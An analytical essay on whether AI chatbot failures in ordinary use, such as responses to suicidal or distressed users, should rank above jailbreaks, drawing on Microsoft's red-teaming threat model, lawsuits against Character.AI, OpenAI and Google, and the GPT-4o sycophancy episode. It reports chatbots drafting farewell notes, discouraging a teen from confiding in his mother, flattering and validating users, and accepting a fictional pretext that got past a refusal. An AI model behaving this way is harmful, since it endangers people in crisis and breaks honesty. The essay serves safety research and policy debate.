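# Should AI failures in ordinary use rank above jailbreaks in severity?

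## The claim and the terms it depends on

A person using an AI chatbot in the normal way, perhaps to talk about grief, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, may receive a harmful reply. Harm can also occur when someone tries to defeat the developer's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Developers, security researchers and regulators have limited time for both problems, so they have to decide which failures are more serious. Some argue that failures in ordinary use should rank above jailbreaks because they reach people who did nothing to cause them. Critics reply that a jailbreak of a very capable model could help an attacker hurt a great many people, and that attackers look for weak points an average user never encounters.

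In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT failed in ordinary use with Viktoria, a young Ukrainian woman living in Poland. According to the BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*, she had come to rely on ChatGPT, talking to it for up to six hours a day, and had spent time in hospital before she began to discuss suicide with it in July. In transcripts obtained by the BBC, ChatGPT assessed the plan she described and drafted a farewell note, which she had said she did not want to write. It sometimes declined to describe methods, but it gave no contact details for emergency services and did not advise her to seek professional help. Viktoria did not act on the replies. She showed them to her mother, agreed to see a psychiatrist, and says her health has improved. OpenAI told the family that the messages were a "violation" of its safety standards. It later said that they came from an earlier version of ChatGPT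 and that it had improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

Also in July 2025, Northeastern University (2025) described an experiment in which the research scientist Annika Marie Schoene asked four leading language models for self-harm advice. She met refusals, then manipulated her way past them and obtained detailed harmful content. The text resembles parts of what Viktoria received, but Schoene was knowingly testing the models rather than seeking help, and she had to work around a refusal to get it.

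Neither case shows how the models of late 2026 behave. Northeastern University reported in 2026 that Schoene and her colleague Cansu Canca had since tested eight chatbots over hundreds of conversations, and that most resisted repeated attempts to get round their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. Results for ordinary conversations are more mixed. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. Most still helped too readily with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes in the same reply that urged the user to find support. Drafting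 a note, as in Viktoria's transcript, is therefore a failure that current models still show.

### Terms

An ordinary use path is a way of reaching a failure through normal use of a product, without intending to defeat its safeguards. A benign user does not intend to cause harm or defeat safeguards. An adversarial user deliberately tries to make the system break its rules. A jailbreak is a deliberate way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by over 100 experts, defines jailbreaking similarly.

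*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) draws a related distinction between safety evaluation and jailbreak evaluation. In safety evaluation, testers send a hazardous request unaltered and check whether the model gives a violating answer. In jailbreak evaluation, they rework the same request with an adversarial technique and measure how far the model's safe behaviour degrades. This distinction is useful, but it does not quite isolate ordinary use, because a criminal can make a hazardous request in plain words without a jailbreak. A single test prompt also poorly represents Viktoria's conversations, which turned to suicide after six months of growing reliance on the chatbot.

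Severity is how bad the harm is if the failure occurs. Exposure is how many people or conversations enter the situation in which the failure can occur. Expected harm puts them together with the chance of failure:

expected harm = exposure × chance of failure × harm per failure

OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 0.15%, appear to express suicidal thoughts, the BBC reported. If, as a purely hypothetical rate, one in 10,000 of those people received a seriously harmful reply in a given week, there would be 120 failures that week. At one in 100,000, there would be 12. OpenAI's estimate doesn't include the rate of harmful replies, so it can't show how many people come to harm.

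Many writers use "risk" for the combination of likelihood and severity, as Bengio and colleagues do, and keep "severity" for the harm alone. Scoring systems use "severity" less strictly. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that adds up four scores: uplift (what the model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and information allow), how many different tasks the jailbreak works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The last two have more to do with likelihood than with harm. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0 to 10 score for software vulnerabilities, also counts how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness. So two people who agree on how bad a failure would be can still give it different "severity" scores.

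### Microsoft's version of the claim

The clearest published statement that ordinary-use failures are worse than jailbreaks comes from Microsoft's AI red team. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, acting as an attacker or an ordinary user. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025) draws on that work to set out a threat model, a structured description of how a system might cause harm.

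Bullwinkel and colleagues' threat model has five parts. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate. The techniques are the steps that lead to the failure, which the team matches to public catalogues of attack methods where it can. The weakness is whatever in the system makes the failure possible, and the impact is what follows from the failure. The actor may be a scammer or a typical chatbot user, and they state that the framework "does not assume adversarial intent". Two of their case studies show how it handles each kind of actor.

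| Part | Chatbot and distressed user | Language model and scammer |
|---|---|---|
| System | A chatbot built on a language model | A state-of-the-art language model |
| Actor | A user in distress | A scammer |
| Techniques | Long conversations in which the user expresses depressive thoughts or an intention to self-harm | A jailbreak, then speech tools that let the model talk with a victim |
| Weakness | Improper safety training | Insufficient safety training |
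| Impact | Possible damage to the user's mental health and wellbeing | Financial loss, identity theft and other harm to the victim |

The entries for weakness are almost identical, but the cases differ in who gets hurt. The scammer hurts somebody else, whereas the distressed user both triggers the failure and suffers from it.

For the distressed-user study, the team tested several situations, including a user who had lost a loved one, one seeking mental health advice and one who expressed an intention to self-harm. The team was also writing guidelines for such tests with colleagues at Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines, unfinished when the paper appeared, were to cover the information testers need to set up a scenario, examples that help them tell acceptable behaviour from risky behaviour, and potential harms to the user, separated by severity.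 The case study shows that a large company considered the problem worth testing, but it reports no failure rates and so gives little evidence of how often the company's products failed. The team took its categories from catalogues of attacks, which fit this subject awkwardly. The entry for the distressed user lists role-play under "Defense Evasion", although a real user in distress would not be trying to evade anything.

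Bullwinkel and colleagues compare an adversarial user, who deliberately bypasses guardrails to get harmful content, with a benign user who triggers such content inadvertently. In one sentence, they judge the benign user's case "probably worse", even if the content is the same. They add that most AI safety research nonetheless assumes adversarial intent and overlooks the ways systems fail by accident.

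They do not explain why a failure in ordinary use is worse, but two reasons seem plausible. First, the benign user did not ask for the content and may be in a poor state to receive it, while a person who has worked to extract it at least expects it. Second, an attacker can also trigger anything a benign user can trigger by accident, so failures in ordinary use are open to everyone, while those that require a jailbreak are open only to people with the skill or patience to carry one out.

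### The argument in four premises

Microsoft's sentence is a judgement about a single comparison. The fuller argument, that ordinary-use failures should outrank jailbreaks in how people score, test and fix AI systems, needs four premises:

1. Ordinary users reach the failure without trying to.
2. The harm is grave, and the system contributes to it.
3. The reach of these failures and the harm they do together outweigh what jailbreaks cause.
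4. Current practice ranks these failures lower.

The premise about ordinary users seems to hold in a case like Viktoria's, and the Transluce simulations suggest that her case was not isolated. It is harder to apply when a person in crisis rephrases a refused request and tries again, because it is not obvious whether that still counts as ordinary use.

The premise about harm makes two claims, and the claim that the system contributed to the harm is much harder to establish. Viktoria says that reading the chatbot's replies immediately worsened her condition and brought her closer to suicide. Dennis Ougrin, a professor of child psychiatry at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that such messages could be "especially toxic" because they appeared to come from a trusted source, almost a friend. But Viktoria was already seriously unwell when she brought up suicide, and no one can observe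 how she would have fared without the chatbot. The same problem applies to the lawsuits in which families allege that companion chatbots, which are designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, contributed to a death.

Even if everything said so far is true, jailbreaks could still be more severe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If such safeguards do prevent an attack, one jailbreak that gets past them might do more harm than a very large number of harmful conversations. The case for ranking jailbreaks higher rests mostly on this possibility, and its strength depends on how likely such an attack is and how much the model would add to what the attacker could already do.

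The premise about current practice concerns institutions, and the evidence for it so far is only suggestive. Bullwinkel and colleagues' remark about safety research reflects long experience, but it concerns what researchers study and does not show how companies sort the failures that people report to them. Another hint is that Bengio and colleagues define a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that "could be exploited by a malicious actor". Viktoria's conversations involved no malicious actor, so by this definition they need not reveal a vulnerability. However, the same experts treat malfunctions as a risk in their own right, and they define robustness as safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, with or without an attack. The word "flaw" is broader and covers any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not there is an attacker. Longpre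 and Appel (2025) use it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, where they call on developers to support outside researchers who investigate such problems.

The answer also depends on how severity is measured. Anthropic's draft scale covers only cyberattacks. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools receives the lowest rating and no further scoring. That makes sense for cyberattacks, but as a general test of severity it would miss most of what went wrong for Viktoria. Encouragement from something that seems like a friend can hurt a person in crisis even if it contains only information that a search engine could supply.

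### What it means to outrank

People who say that ordinary-use failures should outrank jailbreaks may mean any of three things, and the evidence they need differs greatly between them.

On the most modest reading, ordinary use is a tie-breaker. When two failures would do equal harm, the one people reach without trying ranks higher. Microsoft's remark supports this reading, since Bullwinkel and colleagues compare cases with the same content. But the same content does not always do the same harm. Suppose a chemistry student stumbles on instructions for making a poison, and a would-be poisoner extracts the same instructions with a jailbreak. The poisoner's conversation is clearly the worse incident, because the student will probably close the window. The failure the student stumbled on is still the more serious flaw in the product, because it would have let the poisoner get the instructions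 just by asking. The tie-breaker is therefore safer for ranking flaws than for ranking incidents. It is also most convincing for the harms Bullwinkel and colleagues had in mind, such as hate speech and self-harm content, where the reader is often the person hurt.

The strongest reading of the claim is that any ordinary-use failure outranks any jailbreak. Another of Microsoft's case studies is evidence against it. The team asked an image generator for pictures of people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand to check for stereotypes. An average user could get stereotyped images on any working day, and they do some harm. But few people would want a company to fix this problem before a jailbreak that lets criminals automate fraud, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't suggest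 that it should.

The intermediate reading, that ordinary-use failures do more expected harm in total, matters most for policy. Microsoft's remark cannot establish this because it compares failures with the same content, and in practice the content differs. People in distress and people planning a cyberattack want different things from a model, and the worst outcomes in the two cases differ greatly in size. The team could not have calculated the total from its own tests either. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that testers who find a prompt that elicits a harmful response may still not know how likely it is to do so again, and that what counts as harm can be highly subjective. Those uncertainties affect two of the three factors in the formula for expected harm, the chance of failure and the harm per failure.

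## Companion-chatbot deaths and the dispute over normal use

Much of the detailed public evidence about people who came to harm while talking to chatbots comes from US lawsuits, which bear on the premises about ordinary users and about harm. Court papers need careful reading. A complaint is the plaintiff's account, with quotations that the plaintiff's lawyers chose. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a case before anyone hears evidence, assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A settlement ends the dispute without a decision on the facts.

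### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities and professionals. Users can design their own Characters and give themselves a "persona" that affects how the Characters respond. Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out what his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges happened next.

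Sewell talked to Characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of these exchanges became romantic and sexual. His mother said he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed his problems on social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised to come home to his favourite Character. The chatbot's reply was to come as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came right now, it replied with a message urging him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

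The Character's last message does not mention death, and within the story "home" could mean the place where she lived. The message reads very differently beside an earlier one in which Sewell called his world cruel and himself meaningless, but also promised the Character that he would keep living. His attachment to the Character may have helped him at one point and endangered him at another, so it is hard to judge the chatbot's contribution to his death from a few excerpts.

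Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred all the claims, and that the app was not a product. They also denied having any special relationship with Sewell that would oblige them to protect him. None of these arguments depended on Sewell having misused the app.

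In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Her ruling on product liability separates the app from the words it produced. American courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, and they have rejected product claims over the content of a video game and of *Dungeons & Dragons* literature. But a Florida trial court had accepted that Lyft's app was a product in a case where the plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, alleged that the app had distracted the driver. That claim concerned a defect in the app rather than an idea expressed in it.

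Conway applied the same distinction. Garcia objected to what the Characters told her son, but she also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave the Characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app is a product so far as the claims rest on these design faults. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged faults.

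She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. In Florida a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. Conway relied on the broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. Garcia alleged that the founders had reason to foresee the risk. In 2021, when they worked at Google, the company refused to release their earlier chatbot, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also raised concerns that users might read too much meaning into such models' output.

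Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not ready at that stage to hold that the app's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

The case never reached trial. Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a guide to the court records, that the parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026. In October the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. The docket does not give the terms. After Conway ruled, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the legal scholar Eric Goldman's blog, suggested that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope" about their long-term prospects. The settlement left that prediction untested, and the ruling remains one trial judge's view of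 allegations she had to take as true.

Three other family suits against Character Technologies ended the same way that month, including cases in Texas and Colorado. According to Moen, a plaintiff in New York described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with many claimants, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October 2026. The next day the company filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy process that lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer.

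In its bankruptcy announcement, Character.AI blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and proposed a court-supervised sale (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company was valued at more than a billion dollars in 2023, when it had no revenue, and lost its founders and dozens of other employees to Google the following year. The lawsuits were therefore one of several troubles. The bankruptcy shows that such suits can contribute to a company's collapse, but it is not evidence that Character.AI's chatbots caused the deaths.

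### Raine v. OpenAI

ChatGPT was not designed mainly for companionship, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, did not start using it for that. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, describe how his use changed. In September 2024 he was asking about geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and a month later about the rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was asking why he felt no happiness and telling ChatGPT that his dog and grandmother had died. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming.

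The parents allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources, and kept talking with him after he described several attempts. After he had a difficult conversation with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." Shortly before his death in April 2025, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

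They also allege that OpenAI had ample warning. They say its automatic monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, while Adam's use rose to nearly four hours a day. They count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The flagged messages matter more because, if the figures are right, OpenAI already had a system that detected the danger but did not use it to stop the conversations.

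OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chats shows it did not cause his death. OpenAI also said in the filing that Adam had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used ChatGPT and that other people failed to respond to his distress, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). The company defended its testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and invoked Section 230, a statute that has largely protected online platforms from liability for content on them. How far the statute applies to AI is uncertain.

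OpenAI also disputes the quotations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it described them as "selective portions" of the chats that need more context, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

The two sides disagree less about Adam's history than their language suggests. His parents' own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They dispute whether ChatGPT made things worse. The alleged reply about the sign in his room is some of the best evidence for the family, because Adam was proposing to involve another person and ChatGPT advised against it. If the quotation is fair, ChatGPT steered him away from nearby help. Even so, nobody can show that he would have lived if it had answered differently.

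The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but how much they count depends on what else the chatbot said. A message that gives a hotline number and then answers the dangerous question does not protect the user very well. Transluce found newer models making a similar mistake.

### Gemini on a school laptop

In November 2026 parents in North Carolina sued Google over their 13-year-old daughter's use of its AI on a school-issued Chromebook. Love (2026) summarises the complaint in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*. The girl exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, Google's main AI model, often through a Google Search feature called AI Mode. Many of the messages detailed anxiety, depression and methods of suicide. The exchanges continued for months before the school told her parents. They allege that Google marketed dangerous laptops as safe and added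 AI to its school products without giving parents and administrators fair warning.

Google did not immediately comment. In the same week, it turned off AI tools and Google Search by default for school pupils' accounts, though schools that turn Search back on must accept its AI features. Parents and schools were heavily criticizing the company, so the change is not an admission that the family is right. The suit was only a month old at the start of December, and the number and subject of the messages do not by themselves show that Gemini answered badly. A long conversation about depression may be harmless or even helpful if the replies are good.

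The case is nevertheless strong evidence for the premise about ordinary users, if the replies were harmful. Sewell had to find and download a companion app, whereas this girl, according to her parents, used a search engine on a laptop from her school. Love cites an estimate that Google's operating system ran on 58% of the tablets shipped to American schools the year before, so a great many children have similar access.

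### State suits and the question of liability

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October, all under consumer-protection law, according to Moen. Such laws typically target unfair or deceptive business practices, so a state may be able to win without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. A state's victory would be important for OpenAI but might provide little evidence about whether chatbots contribute to suicides. No court has ruled on any of these suits.

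Families have also continued to sue. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI says a court has combined some of the ChatGPT cases into a single proceeding in California. By 1 December it covered 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

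Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Moen's guide relies on federal dockets and attorneys general's websites, but many of the ChatGPT suits are in California's state courts. Those suits were also undecided. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

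The lack of a verdict is weak evidence either way, because the first companion-chatbot case to produce a substantive ruling ended in a settlement and Raine is little more than a year old. So far, the courts have neither established that chatbots caused harm in these cases nor cleared the companies.

### The circumvention defence

In its answer in Raine, OpenAI disputes the premise that ordinary users reach these failures without trying. The company attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". NBC News lists the terms of use OpenAI relied on: people under 18 may not use ChatGPT without the consent of a parent or guardian, nobody may use it for suicide or self-harm, and users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented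 safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (2025). OpenAI says that Adam tried to get around its guardrails. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that the company was accusing Adam of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Insurance Journal (2025) reports.

OpenAI's list mixes several different ideas. Unauthorised use breaks the company's rules, unintended use departs from what the designers had in mind, and unforeseeable use is use they could not have expected. Whether something is a jailbreak depends on what the user is trying to do, so a use can be unauthorised without being a jailbreak. If Adam's parents had not given consent, his questions about geometry were just as unauthorised as his questions about suicide, but no one would call the geometry questions jailbreaks.

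The rule on self-harm is also a poor guide. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in a version that took effect six months after Adam's death, prohibit using its services for the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm. That clearly covers someone who uses ChatGPT to encourage others to hurt themselves, but much less clearly a teenager who tells it he wants to die. If it did cover him, many people who confide suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT might be breaking the rules when they most need help.

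Adam's parents also argue that OpenAI had planned for such conversations. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood". The new instruction allegedly told the model not to change the subject or leave the conversation, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. There is good reason for such a rule, since a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis feeling rejected. But if OpenAI did adopt it, the company expected people to discuss suicide with ChatGPT and wanted the discussion to continue, so it would be hard to call Adam's conversations, as a whole, unintended or unforeseeable.

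OpenAI's better argument is that Adam deliberately got past particular safeguards. Here the family concedes part of the point.

### Four cases near the boundary

Adam's parents accept that he sometimes gave a false reason for his questions, and their complaint uses the word "circumvent". But they allege that ChatGPT gave him the idea. It told him that it could help if his questions were for a piece of writing, and that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When it answered his next question with crisis resources, he said he was working on a character, and it gave him the information.

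That exchange probably counts as a jailbreak, since Adam seems to have misstated his purpose to get past a refusal. It is an unusual one, though, because the chatbot had suggested the excuse and accepted it after a single short sentence. NBC News reports that, according to the family's suit, the model was instructed to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. That approach helps a novelist with honest questions, but a chatbot often cannot tell the novelist from a person in danger. It had more information about Adam, who had been telling it about his own suicidal thoughts for months.

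The defence also covers only the replies Adam got by giving a false reason. According to his parents, he was writing openly about himself when ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and when it offered to help with the letter, so he did not have to defeat a safeguard to get those replies. OpenAI says the full chats give a different picture. The transcripts could largely settle the matter, because they would show whether Adam had disguised his purpose before each harmful reply.

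Role-play looks different on an app built for it. Sewell also spoke as someone else, through personas called Jaeden and Daenero, but Character.AI offers personas to everybody, so Microsoft's "Defense Evasion" label for role-play would be wrong here. Someone could still misuse a role-play app by inventing a scene to extract forbidden instructions, but Garcia did not allege that her son did this. She said he was too young to understand that the Character was not real. If so, he was not pretending in the way an adult user would be.

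Sewell's case is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary use than Adam's, but it may be weaker evidence about harm, because the words quoted from Sewell's last conversation are more ambiguous than those quoted from Adam's.

A 15-year-old who lies about her age to pass a weak age check and then talks to a chatbot about being lonely is a benign user in the conversation itself. She defeated a safeguard on purpose, but that safeguard controls who gets into the product, and she did nothing to make the replies worse.

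OpenAI could fairly argue that the consent rule exists to involve a parent, and that a teenager who ignores it loses a protection that might have saved him, but this argument would be more persuasive if the company had enforced the rule. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age as 16. Sewell may not have needed to lie about his age. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, and that Garcia alleged users' ages were not confirmed. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts about possible distress, Insurance Journal reports. A teenager who deliberately bypassed working controls like these would be a better example of circumvention than one who never read the terms of use.

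Finally, a user may keep asking after a refusal. People in distress repeat themselves, and a second request need not be an attempt to get around the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can "degrade" during long exchanges, according to the Daily Journal, so a user might get past a refusal just by continuing to talk. Schoene, the Northeastern researcher, kept asking after refusals to find out what would defeat them, but a person in crisis could send some of the same messages without that aim.

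Persistence alone is a poor sign of a jailbreak. A change of tactic is better evidence, such as replacing a true reason for asking with a false one. OpenAI's complaint that Adam failed to heed warnings is also separate from its complaint that he circumvented safeguards. Someone who sees a hotline number and keeps talking has ignored good advice but has not disabled a safeguard, and ChatGPT could still have declined to answer the next question.

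Ordinary use is a matter of degree, with a girl typing into the search engine on her school laptop clearly at one end and a researcher working past a model's refusals to see what it will produce clearly at the other. Adam's conversations fall in between, and some of the replies in them came from more ordinary use than others. It makes more sense to classify each failure by what the user did to reach it than to give one label to a person or to months of chats.

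Neither side's preferred test is enough to decide whether a conversation was normal use. If breaking the terms of use made a conversation abnormal, a company could classify almost any harmful conversation as misuse by writing broader terms. If a user's distress always excused bypassing the chatbot's safeguards, the premise about ordinary users would be true by definition.

Ordinary-use failures seem worse than jailbreaks because users do not have to seek out the harmful output and do not need skill to get it. Only the second consideration applies to Adam's case. He asked for the information, but giving a false reason took no skill or preparation, and almost any other teenager could have done the same. Judged by how many people could cause the failure, a safeguard that one sentence can defeat is much closer to having no safeguard than to one that only an expert can defeat.

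## How ordinary conversations become harmful

Adam Raine got some answers by giving a false reason, but according to his parents he got others just by talking about himself. A conversation can go wrong without anyone tricking the chatbot. A chatbot trained partly on what users like will tend to agree with them. It may match a user's low mood or strange belief, and its reply then becomes part of the text it uses to write the next one. As the conversation gets longer, safeguards that work well on a single alarming message can become less reliable.

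### Training that rewards agreement

A chatbot's model learns first from a large body of text, then from examples of good answers, and then usually through reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model answers many prompts, the developer scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The scores come from "reward signals", which may reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by people. People often like hearing that they are right, which is why *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes sycophancy as a natural side effect of training on what human raters prefer. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good.

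*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 11 widely used models that approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models did this even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too agreeable. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later wrote in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

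The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

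Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness gave generally good results. A small number of users then tried the update, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. OpenAI also runs safety tests before such trials. The ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although the company also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users had liked the model, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

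The user trial was a poor way to catch sycophancy because it measured approval, which the update had made the model better at winning.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that the whole industry had the problem. The episode strongly supports the premise about ordinary users, because people encountered the fault simply by opening ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence of how serious the harm was, because OpenAI treated the behaviour as a safety concern but did not report whether anyone was harmed during those few days.

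### How replies build on one another

A language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has already agreed that a user's colleagues are against her, agreeing again fits the conversation better than suddenly expressing doubt.

In an invented example, Dana has moved to a new town and joined a choir, and rehearsal is the only evening of the week she spends with other people. At one rehearsal she comes in a bar early and a few people laugh. She tells a chatbot that she is mortified, and it replies that anyone would be. The next week she asks if it would be all right to skip a rehearsal. The chatbot says a week off is fine and writes a polite note telling the choir leader that she is busy. Two weeks later she mentions that nobody from the choir has been in touch. The chatbot says that this must hurt, and that she deserves friends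 who notice when she is away. Dana decides she may as well leave, and says the chatbot is easier to talk to anyway. It helps her write a gracious resignation and tells her to come back whenever she wants to chat.

None of these replies breaks a rule, and a kind friend might have said any of them. But Dana has lost her one regular social evening, and the chatbot helped at every step. It never asked what she had enjoyed about the choir or pointed out that the others had probably kept quiet because her note said she was busy. It treated her absence as a sensible rest and their silence as a slight, which made resigning look like the obvious choice.

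A week off is good advice for many people, so it is hard to say which reply a safeguard should have stopped. Mental health staff have a similar difficulty with more serious conversations. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), annotators placed the start of the risk at the same turn in 61.3% of the conversations where at least two of them agreed. They and an automated safety system agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained a risk. It may therefore be easier for a safeguard to assess a whole conversation than to find the bad reply.

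Long conversations also weaken existing safeguards, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI did not explain why this happens, but said it was working to prevent it and looking for ways to make safeguards carry over from one chat to the next.

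OpenAI described a subtler failure in the same post. Someone who has not slept for two nights might say that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and ask curious questions, which could reinforce the belief. He has not asked for anything forbidden, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests would not flag his message.

### Experiments with simulated users

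Researchers cannot ethically steer people with psychosis into bad conversations, so many of them use a language model to play the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta this way. Each simulated user had one of five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance, winning approval for a risky plan or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Each of the 30 resulting profiles had three conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 810. Conversations lasted up to ten turns (one message and its reply). Another model then scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

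Average scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse slowly, some went wrong almost at once, and some recovered. Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated mentally healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved significantly better with them. They suggest this is because a normally helpful reply can feed a particular illness. Reassurance calms most people, for example, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may come back for more and more of it.

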